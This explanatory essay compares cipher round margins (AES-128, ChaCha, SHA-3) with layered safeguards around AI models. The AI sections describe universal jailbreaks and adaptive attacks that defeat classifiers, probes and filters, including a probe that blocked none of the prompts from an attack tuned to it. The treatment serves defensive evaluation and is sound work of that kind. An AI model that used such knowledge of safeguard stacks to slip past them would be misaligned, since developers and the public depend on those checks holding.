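# Security margins in ciphers and in layered AI defences: can the same kind of figure be given for both?

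## Background: cipher rounds and AI safeguard layers

The security margin of a cipher is the part of its design that the best known attack leaves unbroken. Most modern ciphers scramble data by repeating one operation many times, and each repetition is called a round, so the margin is the number of rounds that the attack doesn't break. Companies that run large AI models also use several layers of protection, placing safeguards between the user and a harmful answer so that one may stop what another lets through. A developer might therefore want to publish the same kind of count, giving the number of safeguards that known attacks defeat out of the number in place. Whether the two counts would mean the same thing depends on what each field counts and what it assumes about the attacker.

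### Ciphers, keys and rounds

A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of fixed length. The *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), a US government standard published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, with a key that selects one permutation from the family. Each permutation matches every possible input block (the plaintext) to a different output block (the ciphertext), so the holder of the key can reverse the process. AES uses 128-bit blocks and a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

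The cipher builds this matching by repeating a set of steps, and each repetition is called a round. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) describes one round of AES, in which the cipher replaces each of the block's 16 bytes with an entry from a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with key material. The next round does the same to the output. The key material changes each round because a procedure called the key schedule expands the original key into a series of subkeys. A single round is easy to undo, and the cipher's strength comes from applying many of them.

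An attacker can, in principle, break any block cipher by trying every key. Given some plaintext and the matching ciphertext, the attacker encrypts the plaintext under one candidate key after another until the right ciphertext appears. Each added bit doubles the number of candidates, so a 128-bit key has 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the full search takes 2^128 trial encryptions. The attacker finds the right key about halfway through on average, so Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) put the average at 2^127 in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, NIST's account of how it chose AES from five finalists. A million machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need some ten trillion years to try all the keys.

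A cipher offers n bits of security when the best attack on it takes about 2^n operations. A sound cipher with a 128-bit key therefore offers 128 bits, and an attack that took 2^100 operations would reduce that to 100. The attacker would have about 270 million times less work to do, but 2^100 operations are still far beyond anyone's reach. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who imagined such an attack in 2000 and called it an academic break, useless to anybody who wants to read encrypted traffic. An academic attack takes less work in theory than trying every key, but nobody could ever run it, whereas somebody could run a practical attack now or soon. The research literature counts both as attacks.

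Besides operations, an attack may need a great deal of memory, and it nearly always needs data, meaning plaintexts together with their ciphertexts under the secret key. A known-plaintext attack can use any such pairs. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the plaintexts and gets the key's owner or device to encrypt them. Nechvatal and colleagues noted that almost all the attacks then known on shortened versions of the finalists required more than 2^30 chosen plaintexts, over a billion encryptions. Published attacks on DES, the older US standard, required 2^43 known plaintexts or 2^47 chosen ones, and NIST knew of no case in which anyone had carried them out. Analysts still assume the attacker has this much access, because a cipher that withstands an attacker with generous access will also withstand one with less.

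Analysts usually have no attack to publish on the full version of a good cipher. When NIST chose among the five finalists, nobody had reported an attack on the full version of any of them. Analysts therefore attack versions with fewer rounds, where the relation between input and output is simpler and patterns are more likely to survive. An analyst who has broken five rounds can then try to break six.

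Such a reduced-round attack has no obvious implication for the full design. Nechvatal and colleagues pointed out that a shortened cipher is strictly a different algorithm, and that a cipher could be secure with n rounds even if it failed with n − 1. They still thought it prudent to estimate a margin, because cryptanalysts routinely build on reduced-round attacks and attacks improve over time. Aumasson is more optimistic about these results and regards most of them as failed attacks, since capable people spent serious effort on a cipher and broke only part of it. He worries more about a cipher with no published attacks, because people may not have looked hard for one. The number of unbroken rounds is therefore informative only if people have tried to break them.

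The count itself is simple. Write R for the full number of rounds and r for the largest number that any known attack breaks. The round margin is R − r rounds or, as a share of the whole design,

(R − r) / R

If the best attack on a 20-round cipher breaks 12 rounds, the cipher has a margin of 8 rounds, or 40%. For AES with a 128-bit key, the attack that Nasr and Carlini improved breaks seven of the ten rounds, which leaves a margin of 30%. Some authors prefer the "safety factor", the ratio of total rounds to broken rounds (R/r). A safety factor of 2 is equivalent to a margin of 50%. Some people who sent NIST comments during the AES competition wanted a cipher with a safety factor of 2.

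A cipher's security in bits measures how much computation the best known attack on the whole cipher needs, while its margin is the number of further rounds that attacks on shortened versions would have to cover to break the whole cipher. A cipher can have its full 128 bits of security with a wide margin or a thin one. In *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, NIST's reassessment twenty years on, Mouha (2021) treats the margin as helpful in judging how much a reduced-round attack matters, but cautions that no single figure can measure an algorithm's security.

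### The layers around an AI model

A company that offers a large language model (a program that generates text in reply to a user's request) wants to answer almost everyone almost all the time, but to withhold a narrow range of help, above all with biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. Each component it installs to stop such use is called a safeguard layer. A system's layers, in the order they run, form its stack.

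OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, describes one stack of safeguards. A small, fast model called a classifier checks whether messages concern biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If they do, they go to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which determines where the generated response falls in a catalogue of threats and blocks the response if the risk is high. Other systems split this work between an input filter, which examines the request, and an output filter, which examines the answer.

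The language model is also a safeguard layer. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones. This training makes the models tend to refuse, but a determined user can sometimes overcome that tendency. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the adversarial cybersecurity requests in the company's own collection, and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%.

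Another layer monitors the model's internal activity while the model is writing. At every step, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce the next piece of text. A probe is a very simple classifier that takes these activations as input, and it needs little extra computation because the model has already produced them. Sol and Terra have classifiers of this kind. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a stack in which a probe first screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads the request and answer together. The stack adds roughly 1% extra computation.

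The remaining layers can act long after a single reply. OpenAI monitors accounts, and those that trigger the monitors often enough get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. The company can then tighten the blocking for an account, cut off its access to sensitive capabilities or ban it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also describes a link between layers, in which the model itself refuses more for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The last layer is incident response. When someone reports a way through the stack, staff reproduce it, change the safeguards and test again.

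AI developers commonly layer refusal training, input and output filters, probes, account monitoring and incident response, though the selection and order vary. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) add a layer that OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe, which intervenes as the model picks its next words. They also note that developers rarely state the reason for stacking layers, which is that one detector may catch what another misses.

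A block of plaintext passes through every round of a cipher, but a request to an AI system may skip several safeguard layers. In a two-stage design, most requests never reach the stronger classifier. OpenAI gives researchers it has vetted a more permissive configuration. Luna has no activation classifiers.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Developers define "many" differently. OpenAI asked its outside testers for prohibited output on multiple examples, as a first screen before longer tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper behind Anthropic's system, describes a harder target for testers, who had to consistently get highly detailed answers to every question in a set about weapons. By either standard, a universal jailbreak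 is the closest counterpart to an attack on a cipher, because a cipher attack is of little interest if it works for only a few keys.

### What the attacker knows

A count of broken rounds or beaten layers means little unless we know what information the attacker had. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which in its modern form is that security must rest on the choice of key alone, and that designers should treat everything else as public. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist whose 1883 survey of military cryptography gave six rules for a good system. The second rule is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". One practical reason for the rule is that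 every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few of them, and those should be easy to replace. If a key is stolen, users can change it and go on using the same cipher.

The number r in the round margin already reflects this assumption, because the analysts who broke those rounds had the complete design. An attacker who obtains the specification therefore learns nothing the analysts didn't know.

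AI developers follow the principle only in part. OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards but withheld an internal report, partly because some of the details could help attackers. It gave outside testers more access, letting them read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time, which a real attacker cannot do. A result from such a test is closer to what a cryptographer would accept than a result from ordinary use of the product. But the stack has no key, so if its inner workings leak, the developer cannot simply change a short string and may have to rebuild or retrain the affected layer.

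An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that defences which looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed against such attackers. In their own experiment, they placed seven safeguards around an openly available language model. One was a probe that, given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, would score the harmful one higher about 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attack that took the probe into account. Researchers at Anthropic, who reported good results with probes that need little compute, likewise wrote that best practice is to have testers attack a classifier adaptively before relying on its scores.

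An attacker of an AI system starts with one advantage over an attacker of a cipher, because every chatbot user can choose the input, an ability that is a special privilege in cryptography. Account monitoring is the main check on how often an attacker can do this.

Despite these differences, a margin can still be counted in layers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds, and the residual is that rate against the whole stack. A developer could measure both with adaptive attackers and record which layers each attack defeated. The layer margin would be the number of layers in the stack minus the most that any one known attack defeats together. If a stack has five layers and the best known attack defeats three, the margin is two layers, or 40%, the same share as for the cipher with 12 of its 20 rounds broken.

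Even for ciphers, Nechvatal and colleagues warned that the number of unbroken rounds may be a poor guide to resistance against new techniques. An AI developer has the same problem and also has difficulty counting layers. Can the developer say "known attacks defeat 3 of our 5 layers" and mean what a cryptographer means by the same statement about rounds? Does any such figure cover an unknown method, a kind of attack that no defender has seen or tested?

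## Calculating the round margin of a cipher

Nearly all the work in calculating the margin, R − r, is in determining r, the number of broken rounds. An analyst has to state what the cipher should withstand and what access the attacker has, look for the attack that breaks the most rounds under those conditions, and decide whether to count an attack that nobody could run in practice. Any of these decisions can change the margin, sometimes from a comfortable figure to zero.

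### Setting the terms and finding the best attack

AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, is usually claimed to provide 128 bits of security. Analysts usually assume an attacker who can choose plaintexts and works against a single unknown key, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes as the most common assumption in the study of such ciphers.

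Attacks differ in what they assume and what they achieve. In a related-key attack, the attacker sees encryptions under the target key and under other secret keys that differ from it in a known way. A distinguisher shows only that the cipher's output differs from random data, without finding the key. Nechvatal and colleagues encountered both during the AES competition, along with attacks that worked for only a small fraction of keys and attacks that needed nearly every possible plaintext with its ciphertext. This variety was one reason they refused to sum up a finalist's margin in a single measurement. They used the number of broken rounds out of the total only as a first approximation.

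On the usual terms, the best attack on AES-128 covers seven rounds. It is a type of meet-in-the-middle attack. Nasr and Carlini explain an early attack of this type, which reaches seven rounds by building on a four-round core. The attacker considers 256 inputs to these four rounds that differ in a single byte. Taking one byte of each output gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 such sequences, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes of internal data determine the whole sequence. The attacker lists these in advance, guesses enough of the key to strip away one round before the core and two rounds after it, and rejects the guess if the resulting sequence is not on the list.

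Removing outer rounds takes a lot of computation. The five-round attack requires guessing two bytes of key, which have 2^16 possible values, and the seven-round attack requires guessing nine bytes, which have 2^72. The list of 2^200 entries also made the early attack slower than trying every 128-bit key, so the attack didn't count against AES-128 until later researchers shrank the list. Two results in July 2026, one by Nasr and Carlini and the other by Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, reduced the work needed for the seven-round attack. Neither extended it to an eighth round, so the margin didn't change.

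The attack used to calculate the margin also has to work. The designers of Twofish, an AES finalist, reported an attack on nine of its 16 rounds and later explained why it did not work. The best attack they then knew of reached six rounds, so the correction raised the margin from seven rounds to ten. Such errors are hard to spot when nobody can run the attack. Tezcan, Leander and Hadipour (2025), in *Cryptanalysis*, urge analysts to test theoretical attacks by experiment on reduced versions whenever they can. Nasr and Carlini ran their complete attack only on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key.

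### Academic and practical margins in late 2026

Stream ciphers and hash functions also repeat rounds, so analysts can calculate margins for them. Daniel J. Bernstein's ChaCha is a stream cipher, which turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bits that the sender combines with the message. SHA-3, which its designers called Keccak, is a hash function. It condenses an input of any length into a short fingerprint.

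| Design | Full rounds | Broken academically | Academic margin | Broken practically | Practical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30%) | 6 | 4 (40%) |
| ChaCha, 256-bit key | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 (62.5%) | 5 | 15 (75%) |
| SHA-3 | 24 | depends on the claim | depends on the claim | 5 | 19 (79%) |

The academic figure for AES-128 rests on an attack that needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which no one could collect. For the practical figure, *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) puts the limit at six rounds. A six-round attack published in 2000 takes about 2^44 operations and 2^35 chosen plaintexts, or roughly half a terabyte of data.

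In *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report the best attacks yet on ChaCha, which take about 2^142 operations for seven rounds and 2^242 for seven and a half. Both need fewer than the 2^256 operations of a full key search. Counting only whole rounds gives an academic margin of 13 of the 20 rounds, or 65%.

The practical figure for ChaCha is less clear-cut. An attack breaks five rounds with about 2^16 operations and as much data. The best attack on six rounds takes 2^57 operations, which Aumasson thinks a small cluster of graphics processors could do in minutes, but it also needs 2^55 outputs from the cipher, more than two billion gigabytes. The table lists that attack as academic because it needs so much data. An analyst who looked only at the computation would call six rounds practically broken and give a margin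 of 14.

A hash function has no key to find. Its designers claim, among other things, that it is infeasible to find a collision (two inputs with the same fingerprint) or an input that matches a given fingerprint. Researchers have produced actual collisions for five-round versions of SHA-3, in one case after 40 hours on graphics processors. The attacks for finding a matching input that Aumasson listed in the first version of *Too Much Crypto* reached four rounds and needed at least 2^207 operations. A single academic figure for SHA-3 would have to mix such results, so the table leaves it out.

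Aumasson proposed four grades to replace the single word "broken". A design is *analysed* if the best attack exploits its structure but does no better than generic methods, such as trying every key, once all the resources it needs are counted. It is *attacked* if the attack takes fewer operations than any generic method but remains physically impossible, such as 2^220 operations against a 256-bit key. It is *wounded* if the attack takes around 2^100 operations, because further improvements could make the attack practical, and *broken* if it takes around 2^80. Users need do nothing about an analysed or attacked design, may want to replace a wounded one, and must replace a broken one.

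These grades rate the seven-round attack on AES-128 as less serious than the academic count does. The 2013 version of that attack needed 2^99 operations and 2^90 blocks of storage, which puts it close to Aumasson's example of an analysed cipher (2^100 operations and 2^80 units of memory against a 128-bit key). He reasons that anyone who could build such a memory could build processors instead. About 270 million processors, each trying different keys, would search all 2^128 keys in the time one processor takes for 2^100 steps, and they would need far less hardware than the attack's memory.

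Which attacks count as practical also depends on the analyst's judgement. In *Speed, speed, speed*, Bernstein quotes Aumasson's earlier charts as showing 50% of AES-128's rounds, or five, practically broken. By 2025 Aumasson put the number at six, while also reporting no meaningful progress against AES. The six-round attack, which takes little computation, had been in print since 2000, so the practical margin fell from 50% to 40% without a new attack.

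Practical attacks alone are a poor basis for a margin, because an academic attack can quickly become practical. This happened recently with LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found an attack on the same 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. This immediately reduced the margin based on practical attacks, but not the one based on academic attacks, which already counted those 13 rounds as broken.

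### Attacks that reach every round

*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) described the first attack that recovers the key of the full ten-round AES-128 with less computation than trying every key. It takes about 2^126.1 operations, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. Under a literal reading, r is then 10 and the margin is zero. The Register (2011) used the word "broken" in its headline and, after many complaints, replied that in cryptography any attack faster than brute force breaks a cipher.

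Fifteen years later, analysts still say the best attack on AES-128 breaks seven of its ten rounds, and they mention bicliques separately. One reason is that the biclique attack gains little. It does a little over a quarter of the work of a full search and needs 2^88 plaintexts with their ciphertexts. It may not be faster in practice. Aumasson considers it less efficient than brute force, although a software comparison on Intel processors found it 17% faster.

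The better reason is that the technique speeds up the search through all the keys rather than exploiting a weakness that fades after a certain number of rounds. Other researchers have extended it to every cipher that works by repeating rounds. If bicliques counted, all of those ciphers would have a margin of zero, no matter how many rounds were added. The loss of two bits belongs in the cipher's stated security level, which it lowers only slightly.

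A distinguisher can cover more rounds than the cipher has. Researchers have described one for 12 rounds of AES, two more than AES-128 has, that takes about 2^82 computations. It applies when the attacker already knows the key and wants only to show that the cipher behaves differently from a random permutation. This can matter to someone building a hash function from a block cipher, where no key is secret, but it doesn't help anyone read encrypted messages. For BLAKE2b, a 12-round hash function that Aumasson helped design, a distinguisher on the core component covers 8.5 rounds and takes 2^474 operations, while the best attack that finds an input for a given fingerprint covers at most 2.75 rounds. The margin is 29% if calculated from the distinguisher and 77% if calculated from the attack.

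Related keys have a similar effect. An attacker who can obtain encryptions under four suitably related keys can break all 14 rounds of AES-256, the version with the longest key, in about 2^99.5 operations. *Moving a Step of ChaCha in Syncopated Rhythm (Extended Version)* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the first related-key attack on eight rounds of ChaCha, which would cut its academic margin from 12.5 rounds to 12. A system that draws its keys independently at random doesn't give an attacker keys like these.

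An analyst can also assume a much weaker attacker than usual. Kara and Balıkçı (2026), in *Multi-Diagonal Truncated Differentials and Ciphertext-Only Attacks on Reduced-Round AES*, consider an eavesdropper who sees only ciphertexts and knows that the messages are in English. Even this attacker can recover the key of six-round AES, at least on paper. AES-128 therefore has the following margins, depending on which attack an analyst accepts:

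| Attack | Rounds covered | Margin of AES-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Key recovery from ciphertexts of English text | 6 | 4 (40%) |
| Practical key recovery with chosen plaintexts | 6 | 4 (40%) |
| Academic key recovery with chosen plaintexts | 7 | 3 (30%) |
| Biclique key recovery | 10 | 0 |
| Distinguisher for a known key | 12 | none |

Even the total number of rounds can be uncertain. MARS, another AES finalist, has 16 keyed core rounds surrounded by 16 unkeyed mixing rounds. Analysts had broken 11 core rounds without the mixing rounds, but only five with them. Nechvatal and colleagues counted the broken rounds as 11 of 16, 5 of 16, 21 of 32 if the mixing rounds count fully, or 7 of 18 if they count as two rounds in total. These counts give margins from 31% to 69%. They judged the margin high in every case, although they called the 30% margin of the cipher that became AES only adequate.

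### How much margin is enough

There is no agreed threshold for calling a margin "high" or "adequate". *Our comments on Rijndael-256-256 and similar ciphers*, a contribution to a public NIST discussion, proposes a cipher with a 512-bit block and describes 18 rounds as giving a high margin. Attacks on seven rounds of AES would carry over to 14 rounds of this cipher, which leaves a margin of only four rounds in 18, or 22%, though the attacks would also become enormously more difficult.

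Bruce Schneier, one of the designers of Twofish, said in 2009 that if analysts can break n rounds of a cipher, its designer should use 2n or 3n (quoted in Aumasson). That means a safety factor of 2 to 3, or a margin of 50% to 67%. AES-128 falls well short, with a safety factor of about 1.4. Schneier saw no reason to abandon AES, but he wanted 16, 20 and 28 rounds for the three key sizes instead of 10, 12 and 14, and perhaps more, to avoid repeated revisions of the standard. Sixteen rounds would give AES-128 a margin of 56%.

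In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, now called AES, knowing that its round margin was thinner than that of Serpent, another finalist. By NIST's own count, attacks then covered six or seven of Rijndael's ten rounds and at most nine of Serpent's 32. On the usual terms, attacks on AES-128 still reach only seven rounds, so the thin margin has lasted a quarter of a century.

Aumasson takes that record as grounds for removing rounds. He proposed nine for AES-128, eight for ChaCha and ten for SHA-3, which would make them about 1.1, 2.5 and 2.4 times as fast. He argues that designers sensibly start with many rounds, because an early break would ruin their chances in a competition, but that nobody lowers the number once the design becomes a standard, even after decades of failed attacks. He adds that for an intruder who wants the secret, finding a software flaw takes far less effort than carrying out any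 attack with 2^80 operations. In *Too Much Crypto explained*, which he edited heavily from a draft by the model GPT-5.5, Aumasson puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a further large margin for a design already beyond realistic attack.

One of his illustrations is weaker than he thought. He imagined an attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 operations, carried out by an attacker who has ten billion processors, each testing ten billion keys a second, and who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of success. The first version of the paper gave the time needed as more than twelve thousand years. The correct figure is about twelve thousand seconds, or three and a half hours. No such machine exists, and the attacker would almost certainly fail, but the example is a better reason to call such a cipher "wounded", as he does, than to be indifferent to the attack.

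Aumasson also hoped for more consistent margins across designs, and whether his round numbers achieve this depends on which attacks are counted. Against practical attacks, the shortened versions of AES-128, ChaCha and SHA-3 would have margins of 33%, 37.5% and 50%. Against academic attacks, AES-128 would have two of its nine rounds unbroken (22%), while ChaCha would have only half a round of its eight (about 6%). Ten-round SHA-3 would satisfy even Schneier's rule if the count is based on practical collisions, which reach five rounds.

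The disagreement is therefore sharpest over ChaCha. In a 2020 talk, when the best attack on seven rounds took 2^238 operations, Aumasson gave three ways to interpret that result. Seven-round ChaCha might be considered broken, because it fails to give 256 bits of security; risky, because somebody might improve the attack; or safe, because the attack is far from practical. He dismissed the first interpretation as irrelevant to real security and said the other two were judgements about risk. The attack has since improved to about 2^142 operations, but it is still impossible to run.

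In November 2025 Aumasson judged that his proposal for eight-round ChaCha still held up, since nobody had published an attack on it. The related-key attack appeared the following month, although it gives the attacker powers that the usual definition of an attack doesn't allow. According to Aumasson, ChaCha's designer, Bernstein, finds eight rounds too risky. Bernstein (2025) was a little milder, acknowledging that eight-round ChaCha was unbroken but recommending 20 rounds unless a need for speed forces a user down to 12 or 8. A reader's comment under Aumasson's post says that the random-number library of the programming language Go already uses eight rounds, and a popular one for Rust uses twelve.

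An impractical attack can permanently change a design's number of rounds, as happened with Keccak. Its designers entered it in NIST's hash competition with 18 rounds. Analysts then found a zero-sum distinguisher for all 18 rounds, meaning a way to construct a set of inputs whose outputs add up to zero. The attack took about 2^1024 operations and threatened neither of the security claims that users of a hash function care about, but the designers raised the number of rounds to 24. Aumasson, who with Willi Meier had introduced such distinguishers for reduced versions of Keccak, calls them perhaps the most meaningless type of attack ever. He still thinks the increase was probably justified, because nobody was sure at the time what the distinguishers implied, and because it kept rival teams from using them to argue that Keccak was imperfect.

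By the end of the competition, Keccak's 24 rounds looked very generous, but a proposal to standardise fewer might have met resistance. The Keccak team later published KangarooTwelve, a faster relative with 12 rounds. They conceded that its margin was smaller but called it comfortable, since the best published collision attacks reached only six rounds. KangarooTwelve therefore has twice as many rounds as those attacks reached, which is exactly Schneier's minimum.

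### Broken rounds as a sign of scrutiny

Analysts can choose how many rounds to attack, so they can nearly always publish something, even when they fail to break the full cipher. That failure is good news for the cipher's users. Claude found Nasr and Carlini's improvement to the seven-round attack on AES-128, but Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, considered it perhaps more significant that the model found nothing stronger.

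Nechvatal and colleagues warned that the round margin is biased against ciphers that attract more scrutiny in a limited time, either because they look simple or because earlier attacks on a related design give analysts somewhere to start. Rijndael descended from an earlier cipher, Square, and its designers published a six-round attack with the design, which others soon extended to more rounds. NIST knew of no attack from outside the design team on a version of Twofish that simply had fewer rounds. Twofish had 10 of its 16 rounds unbroken and Rijndael had three or four of its 10, but part of that difference may reflect how many people had tried to break each cipher.

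Aumasson says that judges eliminated some entrants from the SHA-3 contest and from CAESAR, a later competition for ciphers that also detect tampering, partly because they had received too little cryptanalysis. A wide margin on a little-studied design can shrink quickly once someone studies it. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reported that researchers at Meta, after several weeks of work with AI models, had extended a statistical test of a weakened AEGIS-128L from two rounds to four. The new test needed 65,536 encryptions, whereas the earlier one had needed every permitted input. The researchers found no weakness in the full cipher.

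## Why the rounds of a cipher can be counted

Subtracting seven broken rounds from ten makes sense only if each round adds about as much security as any other. This is roughly true of most modern block ciphers, partly because designers wanted it and partly because repeating one operation is efficient.

### One operation, repeated

AES-128 runs the same steps ten times, and Nasr and Carlini list only two exceptions. The cipher combines the data with key material once before the first round, and the last round leaves out the mixing of bytes in groups of four. In *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, an account of the method behind their design of AES, Daemen and Rijmen (2001) point out that a single kind of round needs less program code and less space on a chip. This uniformity also helps the analyst, because removing one round has much the same effect whichever round it is.

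Every block of plaintext goes through all ten rounds, whatever it contains, so an attacker who can break six rounds cannot look for inputs that went through only six.

A cipher's strength depends on the attacker seeing only the plaintext and the ciphertext, and nothing in between. If an attacker could inspect each round of AES-128 separately, its ten rounds would be no stronger than one. An AES round ends by combining the data with key material by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Anyone who knew the data before and after a single round could work out that round's key material at once. They would then have the whole AES-128 key, because Daemen and Rijmen (1999), in *The Rijndael Block Cipher*, their submission to the AES competition, chose a key schedule that anyone can run backwards.

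Shortened versions of a cipher form a single chain, from one round up to the full number R, and each version contains the one before it. An attacker who can break six rounds can therefore also break five, by applying a sixth round to every ciphertext with a key they choose and running the six-round attack on the result. This argument holds exactly only if each round has independent key material, but it explains why analysts can usually sum up their progress in one number.

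Each further round also greatly increases the attacker's work. The designers' own attack on Rijndael starts from 256 inputs that differ only in a single byte. After three rounds, the 256 values in any byte position XOR to zero, and the attacker tests guesses about the key by checking for this. *The Rijndael Block Cipher* puts the work at 2^9 encryptions for four rounds, 2^40 for five and 2^72 for six. The fifth round thus multiplied the work by about two billion and the sixth by about four billion, and the designers found no way to attack seven rounds with less work than trying every key. Other researchers soon cut the six-round figure to about 2^44, but the standard methods of attack still usually become drastically less effective as the number of rounds increases, as Bar-On and colleagues note in a later study of the exceptions.

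A designer who thinks the margin is too thin can therefore add rounds. Daemen and Rijmen knew of attacks on six rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key, and added four more for a total of ten. They considered this conservative because two rounds make every bit of the data depend on every input bit, so four extra rounds add one complete scrambling at each end of the cipher. The six-round attack also relies on a pattern across four rounds, so a similar attack on ten rounds would need a pattern across eight. For longer keys they added one round for every 32 extra bits, because an attack on a longer key can take more work and still be faster than trying every key.

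They described the number of rounds as a parameter that users could change if security problems arose. But when people asked for more rounds in some of the finalists, Nechvatal and colleagues at NIST objected that for some ciphers nobody had defined the key schedule for a different number of rounds, and that the effect on the existing security analysis was unclear. NIST left every design as submitted.

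### How much four rounds of AES are worth

The designers of AES could calculate how much protection a stretch of rounds gives against one important type of attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two plaintexts with a chosen difference (the XOR of the two blocks) and examines the difference between the ciphertexts. A differential consists of an input difference and an output difference, and its probability is the share of inputs for which the first leads to the second. An attacker who knows a differential with an unusually high probability over nearly all the rounds can use it to test guesses about the key material in the rest.

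Most of an AES round affects differences in a completely predictable way. Combining both blocks with the same key material k leaves their difference unchanged, because k cancels out:

(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y

Anyone can also calculate, without the key, what happens to a difference when the cipher moves and mixes the bytes. The uncertainty comes only from the substitution table, which cryptographers call an S-box. An S-box is active if its two inputs differ. An inactive S-box has equal inputs and therefore equal outputs, so it adds no uncertainty.

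The AES S-box has 256 possible inputs. For any nonzero input difference and any output difference, zero, two or four of those inputs produce that output difference. An active S-box therefore turns a given input difference into a given output difference with a probability of at most 4/256, or 2^-6.

A differential trail specifies the difference at every round, not only at the two ends. Its probability is approximately the product of the probabilities of its active S-boxes, so a designer wants every trail to have many active S-boxes. Daemen and Rijmen proved that any trail through four rounds of AES has at least 25.

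In the proof, the 16 bytes of a block form four columns of four. The mixing step works on one column at a time. The designers chose it so that, in any column with a difference, the number of differing bytes before the step plus the number after it is at least five. One differing byte therefore becomes four, and two become at least three. The step that moves the bytes sends the four bytes of each column to four different columns.

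Let c be the number of columns that contain a difference at the start of the second round, and d the number at the start of the fourth. Each of the c columns is an output of the first round's mixing step, so its bytes before and after that step include at least five differing bytes in total. The first two rounds therefore have at least 5c active S-boxes, and by the same reasoning the third and fourth have at least 5d.

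Now take any column with a difference in the second round's mixing step. Its differing bytes came from different columns, so before the step there are at most c of them. Afterwards the third round sends them to different columns again, and each of those columns still contains a difference at the start of the fourth round, so there are at most d. Before and after together they number at least five, which means that c + d is at least 5 and the four rounds have at least

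5c + 5d ≥ 25

active S-boxes. The probability of a four-round trail is then at most

(2^-6)^25 = 2^-150

Eight rounds contain two such stretches, so their limit is 2^-300. Only 2^127 pairs of 128-bit blocks have any given difference. An attacker who encrypted all of them would have about one chance in eight million of seeing even one pair follow a particular four-round trail.

Differential attacks can typically break two or three more rounds than their trail covers. If no trail through four rounds is usable, a plain differential attack should fail by the seventh round, and the remaining rounds of AES are there to guard against other attacks.

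Even in this calculation, the guaranteed number of active S-boxes does not rise by a fixed amount with each round. It is at least one in one round, five in two and 25 in four, whereas doubling the two-round figure would give only ten. The minimum grows in proportion only when rounds are counted in groups of four, so eight rounds have at least 50.

### What the multiplication leaves unproved

Multiplying probabilities across rounds is justified if a round's effect on a difference does not depend on what happened earlier. Cryptographers usually model the cipher as a Markov cipher, in which the probability that a round with a random key turns one difference into another is the same whatever the data are. If the round keys are also independent, the differences form a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of the next difference depends only on the present one. The probability of a trail,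 averaged over all keys, is then exactly the product of the probabilities of its steps.

AES satisfies the first condition, because XOR with random key material makes the inputs to the S-boxes random. It doesn't satisfy the second, because its eleven 128-bit portions of key material all come from one 128-bit key and so are far from independent.

The average is also taken over all keys, while an attacker faces only one. Many security arguments assume that the probability for most keys is close to the average, which is known as the hypothesis of stochastic equivalence. *Plateau Characteristics* (Daemen and Rijmen, 2007) reports that researchers had seen this hold in toy ciphers but not in ciphers in real use, such as DES. It cannot hold for a four-round trail of AES. For a fixed key, a whole number of pairs follows the trail, so its probability is either zero or at least 2^-127, and never close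 to 2^-150. In the simplest case, a single pair follows the trail for one key in eight million, and none does for the other keys.

The variation between keys can favour the attacker. No two-round trail of AES has a probability above 4/2^32 when averaged over all keys, but for almost every key some trail has a probability of 32/2^32, eight times as high.

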